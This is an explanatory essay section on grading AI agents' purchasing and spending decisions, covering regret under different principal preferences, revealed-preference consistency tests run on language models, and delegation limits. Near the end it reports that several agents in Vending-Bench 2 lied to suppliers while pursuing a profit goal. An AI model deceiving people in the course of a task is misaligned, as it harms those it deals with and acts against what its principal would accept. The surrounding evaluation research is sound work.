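Several of the environments described earlier could supply records for grading. Zhang's time-travel worlds contain runs where the agent looked at a record it should have left alone and succeeded anyway. A grader who reads the rule carefully should mark that look as a mistake, and the solver calculates exactly how large the mistake was. *EcoAgent-Bench*, whose designers checked their labels with scripted agents, could do the same for escalation. However, its labels show which route can succeed, but not always which route is worth its price.

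Graders may find some of these tasks as hard as the agents did. In AlgoWorlds, even the best models usually missed the optimum after buying enough information to find it. A judge built on the same models, with no solver, would probably accept many of the same workable but expensive plans. It might still do well at picking the cheaper of two plans, so the test should cover both grading single plans and comparing pairs.

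The results would be most useful if they were broken down by the size of the mistake. A judge might notice nearly every choice that loses half the achievable value but almost none that lose 2%. A principal could use that judge to screen for serious errors, but not to choose between two good agents. A judge that does well on small puzzles with stated odds has shown only that it can reason from those odds, whereas grading a year of trading with suppliers would require it to estimate the odds first.

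## Whose preferences decide which permitted choice is better?

A solver can produce an answer key for graders only after someone specifies what each result is worth, which the mandate doesn't do. In the example with three reports and a $10 limit, buying A had a regret of 4 when leftover money was worth nothing. The regret fell to zero when each leftover dollar was worth one unit of value, because buying A and buying B and C together then had the same net value of 3.

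A saved dollar may be worth nothing to a department that loses any money it doesn't spend, and more than one unit to a principal with better uses for it. The table shows each purchase's regret for four principals.

| Purchase | Saved dollar worth 0 | Worth 1 | Worth 1.25 | Worth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B and C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| A | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 6 | 1 | 0.75 | 3 |
| C | 7 | 2 | 1.75 | 4 |
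| Nothing | 13 | 3 | 1.5 | 0 |

Buying B and C together is best if a saved dollar is worth less than 1, buying A is best if it is worth between 1 and 1.5, and buying nothing is best above that. Buying only B or only C is never best. An evaluator who knows nothing about the principal's finances can therefore fault an agent for either of those purchases, but can't rank the other three options.

A principal's attitude to risk can also reverse which choice is better. If leftover money is again worthless, a principal who cares only about the average prefers report D, with its even chance of 40 or nothing, to a certain 13 from B and C. For another principal, satisfaction might grow with the square root of value, so each extra unit adds less. B and C then give a satisfaction of √13 ≈ 3.61, while D gives an average of √40/2 ≈ 3.16, the same as a certain 10. For this principal, buying D is a mistake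 with a regret equivalent to 3 units of certain value.

The same cautious principal might still want D if the agent makes many such purchases. Over 100 independent purchases, D brings in 2,000, give or take 200, while B and C bring in 1,300. If the principal cares about the total, D is clearly better. An evaluator therefore has to know whether the principal cares about each run separately or about the total.

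### Testing choices without knowing the goal

Economists can judge choices without knowing the chooser's goal by checking whether one goal could explain all of them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces this approach, called revealed preference, to Paul Samuelson in 1938.

The evaluator records the prices p and the bundle x (the quantity of each good) for every purchase. If the agent bought one bundle when another cost no more, the first is "revealed preferred" to the second. The relation also runs through chains, so if x₁ is revealed preferred to x₂ and x₂ to x₃, then x₁ is revealed preferred to x₃. Write p·x for the cost of bundle x at prices p. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) requires that

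if xₜ is revealed preferred to xₛ, then pₛ·xₜ ≥ pₛ·xₛ.

An agent satisfies the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) if it never buys a bundle when one it has shown it likes at least as much was available for less. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that choices satisfy GARP exactly when a single well-behaved utility function, one that rises with every good, makes each purchase the best affordable one.

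Here is an agent that fails the test:

| Prices of the two goods | Bundle bought | Cost | Cost of the other bundle |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (2, 4) | 10 | 8 |
| (2, 1) | (4, 2) | 10 | 8 |

Each time, the agent buys more of whichever good is more expensive and passes over the bundle it buys at the other prices. If the principal likes (2, 4) at least as much as (4, 2), the second purchase was a mistake, because (2, 4) cost only 8 and would have left 2 to spend on more of either good. If the principal prefers (4, 2), the first purchase was a mistake for the same reason. The evaluator can't tell which purchase was wrong, but knows the agent has some regret, whatever the principal's goal.

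Afriat's efficiency index measures how serious such contradictions are. It shrinks the budgets by a factor e between 0 and 1, so a purchase reveals a preference only over bundles that cost at most e times what the agent spent. The index is the highest e below which no contradiction remains. In the example, the rejected bundle cost 80% of the budget both times, so neither purchase reveals a preference over the rejected bundle once e is below 0.8, and the index is 0.8.

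Andrews (2026) notes in *Revealed Rationality* that the index can equal 1 even when GARP fails, if a rejected bundle costs exactly as much as the chosen one. Drawing the prices at random makes such ties practically impossible.

A score also means little unless we know how an agent choosing at random would score. An agent that picked a random point on each of the two budget lines above would contradict itself only one time in nine, so passing this two-purchase test is almost no evidence of consistency. Longer tests are harder to pass by chance. In *Experimental evidence of physician social preferences*, 25,000 simulated participants who chose at random had an average index of 0.60.

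### Language models with budgets to divide

In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave this kind of test to GPT-3.5 and 347 people. Each participant divided 100 points between two goods 25 times, at different prices. The test had four versions, each with a different pair of goods: two risky assets; money now and money in a month; payments to oneself and to a stranger; and meat and tomatoes. The model took each version 100 times.

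The researchers then changed how they presented the task. In one variation, they quoted each price as the points needed for one unit instead of the units that one point buys. In another, the model had to pick from 11 options on the budget line instead of choosing any division. The table shows the average efficiency index.

| Type of choice | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5, prices quoted the other way | GPT-3.5, 11 options |
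|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Time | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Social | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Food | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

GPT-3.5 was more consistent than people in the original version, but its scores fell sharply, and further than people's, when the presentation changed. Quoting the prices differently didn't change which bundles were affordable, so a chooser with a stable goal would have bought the same things.

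Chen and colleagues suggest that common phrases in the training text, such as "50-50 split", may have led the model to choose the midpoint when the wording was unfamiliar. This can't be the full explanation, because an agent that always spends half its points on each good, or always buys equal quantities, has a perfect index of 1. The low scores mean that the model did neither consistently.

An even split earns a perfect score, so the test can be passed with little thought. Andrews notes that the 2023 test used only two goods and relatively few budgets, and expects richer tests to expose more contradictions. He also cites a 2025 study by Wen, in which models contradicted themselves considerably more often after being told to act as an economist or a biotechnology expert. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes results in this field as sensitive to the prompt, the model,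 its version and the subject matter. A high index from one set of prompts is therefore weak evidence about how the agent will choose in its actual job.

The more recent *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) asks models to choose between statements instead of dividing budgets. It uses 100 statements describing outcomes, each in seven versions from the least to the most attractive. A model chose between every version and each of 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times per pair. If the model has coherent preferences, a more attractive version should never win less often than a less attractive one against the same alternative. The table shows how often this held across all seven versions.

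| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Letting a model reason before answering helped at every size, and the mid-sized model was more coherent than the largest. The test is strict, because one small dip among the seven versions counts as a failure. It also makes some assumptions about goals, because Ajayi and colleagues had one language model write the seven versions, then had another model and human reviewers check their order. A model whose own preferences followed a different order would fail, even if those preferences were perfectly coherent.

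### An agent can be consistently wrong

Suppose the principal in the two-purchase example wants only the first good. With 10 to spend each time, the best agent would buy 10 units at the first prices and 5 at the second, or 15 in total. The agent with the index of 0.8 buys 2 and then 4, or 6 in total. An agent that spends everything on the second good both times buys nothing the principal wants, but its index is 1 because its choices fit a single goal perfectly.

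Choosing consistently doesn't require much intelligence either. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* reports that the worm picks its food as if it were maximising utility. The study adds that satisfying the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP), a test of consistent choice, neither requires nor proves reasoning.

Andrews accepts that a model can satisfy every axiom and still have terrible beliefs and goals. He defends the tests with Afriat's theorem. An agent whose choices are best for some stable goal must pass, and once it has passed, no further test of the same purchases can show that its choices lack a goal. The evaluator then has to ask whether the goal is the principal's. Ajayi and colleagues similarly call coherence "probably a necessary precondition" for trusting an agent outside the situations it was trained on, since its behaviour in one case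 would otherwise be little help in predicting the next.

Consistency is necessary only if all the purchases serve the same goal in the same circumstances. The two purchases in the example could both be right if they were for two people who preferred different goods, or if one person's needs had changed or the agent had learned something about the goods in between. A log of real purchases will contain many such changes, so a low index from a log is weaker evidence of bad judgement than one from a controlled test.

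Evaluators can also test whether an agent's beliefs are consistent. Suppose an agent says a supplier has an 80% chance of delivering and a 40% chance of not delivering. Someone who bets against both at those odds, with half of the total stake on each, is certain to win 0.1 per unit staked. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that such a guaranteed win exists exactly when the stated probabilities break the rules of probability. But even if an agent's beliefs are consistent and its preferences are consistent, the two may be inconsistent with each other. Andrews describes a test of both at once, based on how an agent divides money between claims that pay out in different events, and found no published use of it on language models as of August 2026.

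### Judging choices by a stated standard

In *Measuring AI Decision Quality* (2026), Helzner proposes that evaluators make the goal explicit by specifying the alternatives open to the decision-maker, the possible consequences, preferences among them, and beliefs about how likely each one is. Evaluators must also name the rule for combining beliefs and preferences, because different rules can lead to different choices. With report D at even odds, maximising the average favours D, while avoiding the worst outcome favours B and C.

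An evaluator can vary one input to the decision at a time and check whether the agent adjusts its choices. If a missed lawsuit becomes more expensive, an agent routing insurance claims should send more of them to specialists. If two options have almost the same expected value, it should treat the choice as close. The evaluator can run these tests even when they know only the direction of the principal's preferences and not their exact strength.

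For a graded measure, *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) uses this formula:

probability of choosing option i = exp(α·uᵢ) / sum of exp(α·uⱼ) over all options j,

where uᵢ is the expected utility of option i on a scale from 0 to 1. The number α measures how reliably the agent follows expected utility. At α = 0 it chooses at random, and as α grows it approaches always choosing the best option. With α = 20 and two options that differ by 0.1, it picks the better one 88% of the time. If they differ by only 0.01, it does so 55% of the time. The measure is therefore forgiving when little is at stake, as regret is.

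Helzner tried the method on two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using insurance claims and gambles with partly unknown odds. He collected 300 choices at each of five temperature settings, where higher temperatures make choices more random. On the insurance task, GPT-4o's α fell by about 25 for each one-unit increase in temperature (90% interval 7 to 52). He found no clear change for Claude, but his experiment could have missed a change as large as GPT-4o's.

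The method estimates an agent's utilities and beliefs from its choices, but it can't easily separate the two. Suppose an agent pays 2 to send a claim to a specialist. It may believe there is a 10% chance of a lawsuit costing 30, or a 30% chance of one costing 10. The expected loss is 3 in both cases, so the agent would make the same choice under either belief.

A high α from this method therefore means that the agent reliably follows some set of beliefs and preferences, which may not be the principal's. Helzner warns that a consistent system can be wrong about probabilities or utilities. If the evaluator instead fixes the utilities to match the principal's and supplies defensible probabilities, the method measures something close to step regret. But the evaluator must then find out what the principal wants, which was the original difficulty.

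### Why principals set limits instead of stating goals

If the goal matters so much, principals could be expected to write it down. The economist Bengt Holmström explained in work from 1977 and 1984 why they often set limits instead. He studied a principal who needs a decision from someone better informed but possibly biased, and who can't correct the bias with payments. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) gives the problem in one formula:

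choose the permitted set D to maximise E[ u_P(y*(θ), θ) ],

where θ is what only the agent knows, y*(θ) is the agent's favourite action in D, and u_P is the principal's utility. The principal's only control is over which actions to permit. Alonso and Matouschek (2004), in *Relational Delegation*, give the example of companies that let division managers approve projects up to a certain size and leave larger ones to their superiors.

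Suppose the ideal spending on a project is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, and only the manager learns the figure. The manager likes large projects and always wants to spend $25 more than the ideal. Let the owner's loss be the square of the gap between actual and ideal spending.

| Owner's rule | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Always spend $50 | 833 |
| Manager decides freely | 625 |
| Manager decides, up to $75 | 417 |

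No other upper limit does better for the owner than $75. When the owner's ideal is $90, this limit holds spending to $75, although the owner and the manager both want more. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) explains that the owner should accept this because the manager would choose the larger amounts too often under a higher limit. When the owner's ideal is $20, the manager spends $45, which is permitted but more than twice what the owner wants.

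An evaluator who knew all the owner's assumptions could infer the manager's $25 bias from the $75 limit. But the limit is the same whether the owner's ideal is $20 or $90, so it contains no information about what the owner wants on a particular project.

Limits can be an even worse guide when the principal doesn't know which circumstances are likely. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks for the rule with the smallest worst-case loss. In its model, if the manager always wants $50 more than the ideal, any fixed set of permitted amounts has a worst-case loss of at least 2,500. The best randomized rule reduces this to about 1,665. It always permits a default of about $41, never permits anything between $41 and $59, and sometimes permits a range of higher amounts with randomly drawn limits.

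This rule forbids spending $50 even when the owner would want that. If it permitted $50, the manager would choose it when the ideal was $0. The gap in the permitted amounts exists because of the manager's temptations, so an evaluator who inferred the owner's preferences from it would get them wrong.

(He and colleagues also use the word "regret", but they compare the result with what a fully informed owner would choose. Their figure therefore includes losses caused by the limits as well as by the manager's choices.)

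The theory only partly fits AI agents. It assumes that the agent picks its favourite permitted action, while the experiments with budgets and statements suggest that language models often have no stable favourite. But an agent can have a bias in Holmström's sense without selfish motives. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, spent more on easy questions in *EcoAgent-Bench* because it had a larger budget, and a tight cap is a sensible response to that.

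Holmström's principal knows what it wants in every circumstance, but real principals usually can't list all the circumstances. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI system's stated objective to a contract that does not specify the intended behaviour in every situation. Contracts between people are also usually, and perhaps unavoidably, incomplete. People fill the gaps by drawing on a structure outside the contract, and the paper proposes research on AI systems that could do the same.

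A shop owner who tells an employee to maximise profit would not normally need to add that lying to suppliers is unacceptable. The agents in Vending-Bench 2 had a similar instruction about their bank balance, and several lied. When a principal leaves something out of a mandate, they may be indifferent to it or may have thought it too obvious to include. An evaluator who always assumes indifference will give an agent full credit for profits that the principal would have refused.

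### Finding out what the principal wants

An evaluator can try to get the missing preferences from the principal, and different methods demand different amounts of work.

| Method | What the principal does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | States what a saved dollar is worth | The principal may never have thought about it |
| Choice between two options | Picks the better purchase | Each answer gives only an upper or lower limit |
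| Dividing a budget | Spends a fixed sum at changing prices | Needs many tasks, and wording can change the answers |
| Gamble with known odds | Names a certain amount that is just as good | May not resemble the real decision |
| Past decisions | Nothing new | Beliefs and preferences are mixed together |

For the three reports, two simple choices by the principal may be enough. If the principal prefers A to B and C, a saved dollar is worth at least 1. If the principal also prefers A to buying nothing, a saved dollar is worth at most 1.5. Choosing A has no regret anywhere in that range, so the evaluator doesn't need the exact figure. If the principal instead prefers B and C to A, that one answer is enough, since a saved dollar is then worth at most 1.

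Dividing a budget gives more information per answer, because the principal picks a point on a continuous scale. Chen and colleagues used choices in the social task to estimate the weight participants gave to their own payment, where 1 is completely selfish and 0.5 treats both people equally. The weight was 0.735 for people and 0.512 for GPT-3.5. An agent that filled gaps in its mandate with its own tendencies would therefore give away money that a typical person would keep, and an evaluator who inferred the goal from the agent's behaviour would approve of this.

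Chen and colleagues made these estimates only for participants with an index of at least 0.95, because choices that contradict each other don't indicate a single goal. For the same reason, if a principal's answers have an index of 0.8, an evaluator can't calculate precise regret from them, however well the agent behaves.

An evaluator can separate preferences from beliefs by asking about gambles with known odds, since nobody has to guess the probabilities. *SEU Sensitivity* (Helzner, 2026) describes this as the standard solution in decision theory. For report D at even odds, the evaluator could ask what guaranteed value would be as good as an even chance of 40 or nothing. B and C are the right purchase if the answer is below 13, and D is if it is above 13.

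Recovering a complete set of preferences this way is much harder. In Helzner's simulations of a decision-maker's choices, replacing 25 of 50 choices under unknown odds with gambles under known odds narrowed the uncertainty about utilities by only 0.8%. Asking only the few questions whose answers could change which agent ranks higher is more practical.

When the principal can't or won't answer, the evaluator can report where the ranking changes, so that each reader can apply the result to their own situation. An agent that always buys B and C is better than one that always buys A for every principal who values a saved dollar at less than 1, and worse for those who value it at more.

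The principal may also be an organisation whose members disagree. Suppose the head of research places no value on returned money, while the head of finance values each returned dollar at 1.25. If an agent buys A, research loses 4 units of value and finance loses none. If it buys B and C, finance loses 1 unit and research loses none. The total loss is smaller with B and C if a unit of value to research counts the same as a unit to finance. The organisation has to decide whether it does before anyone can say which agent chose better.
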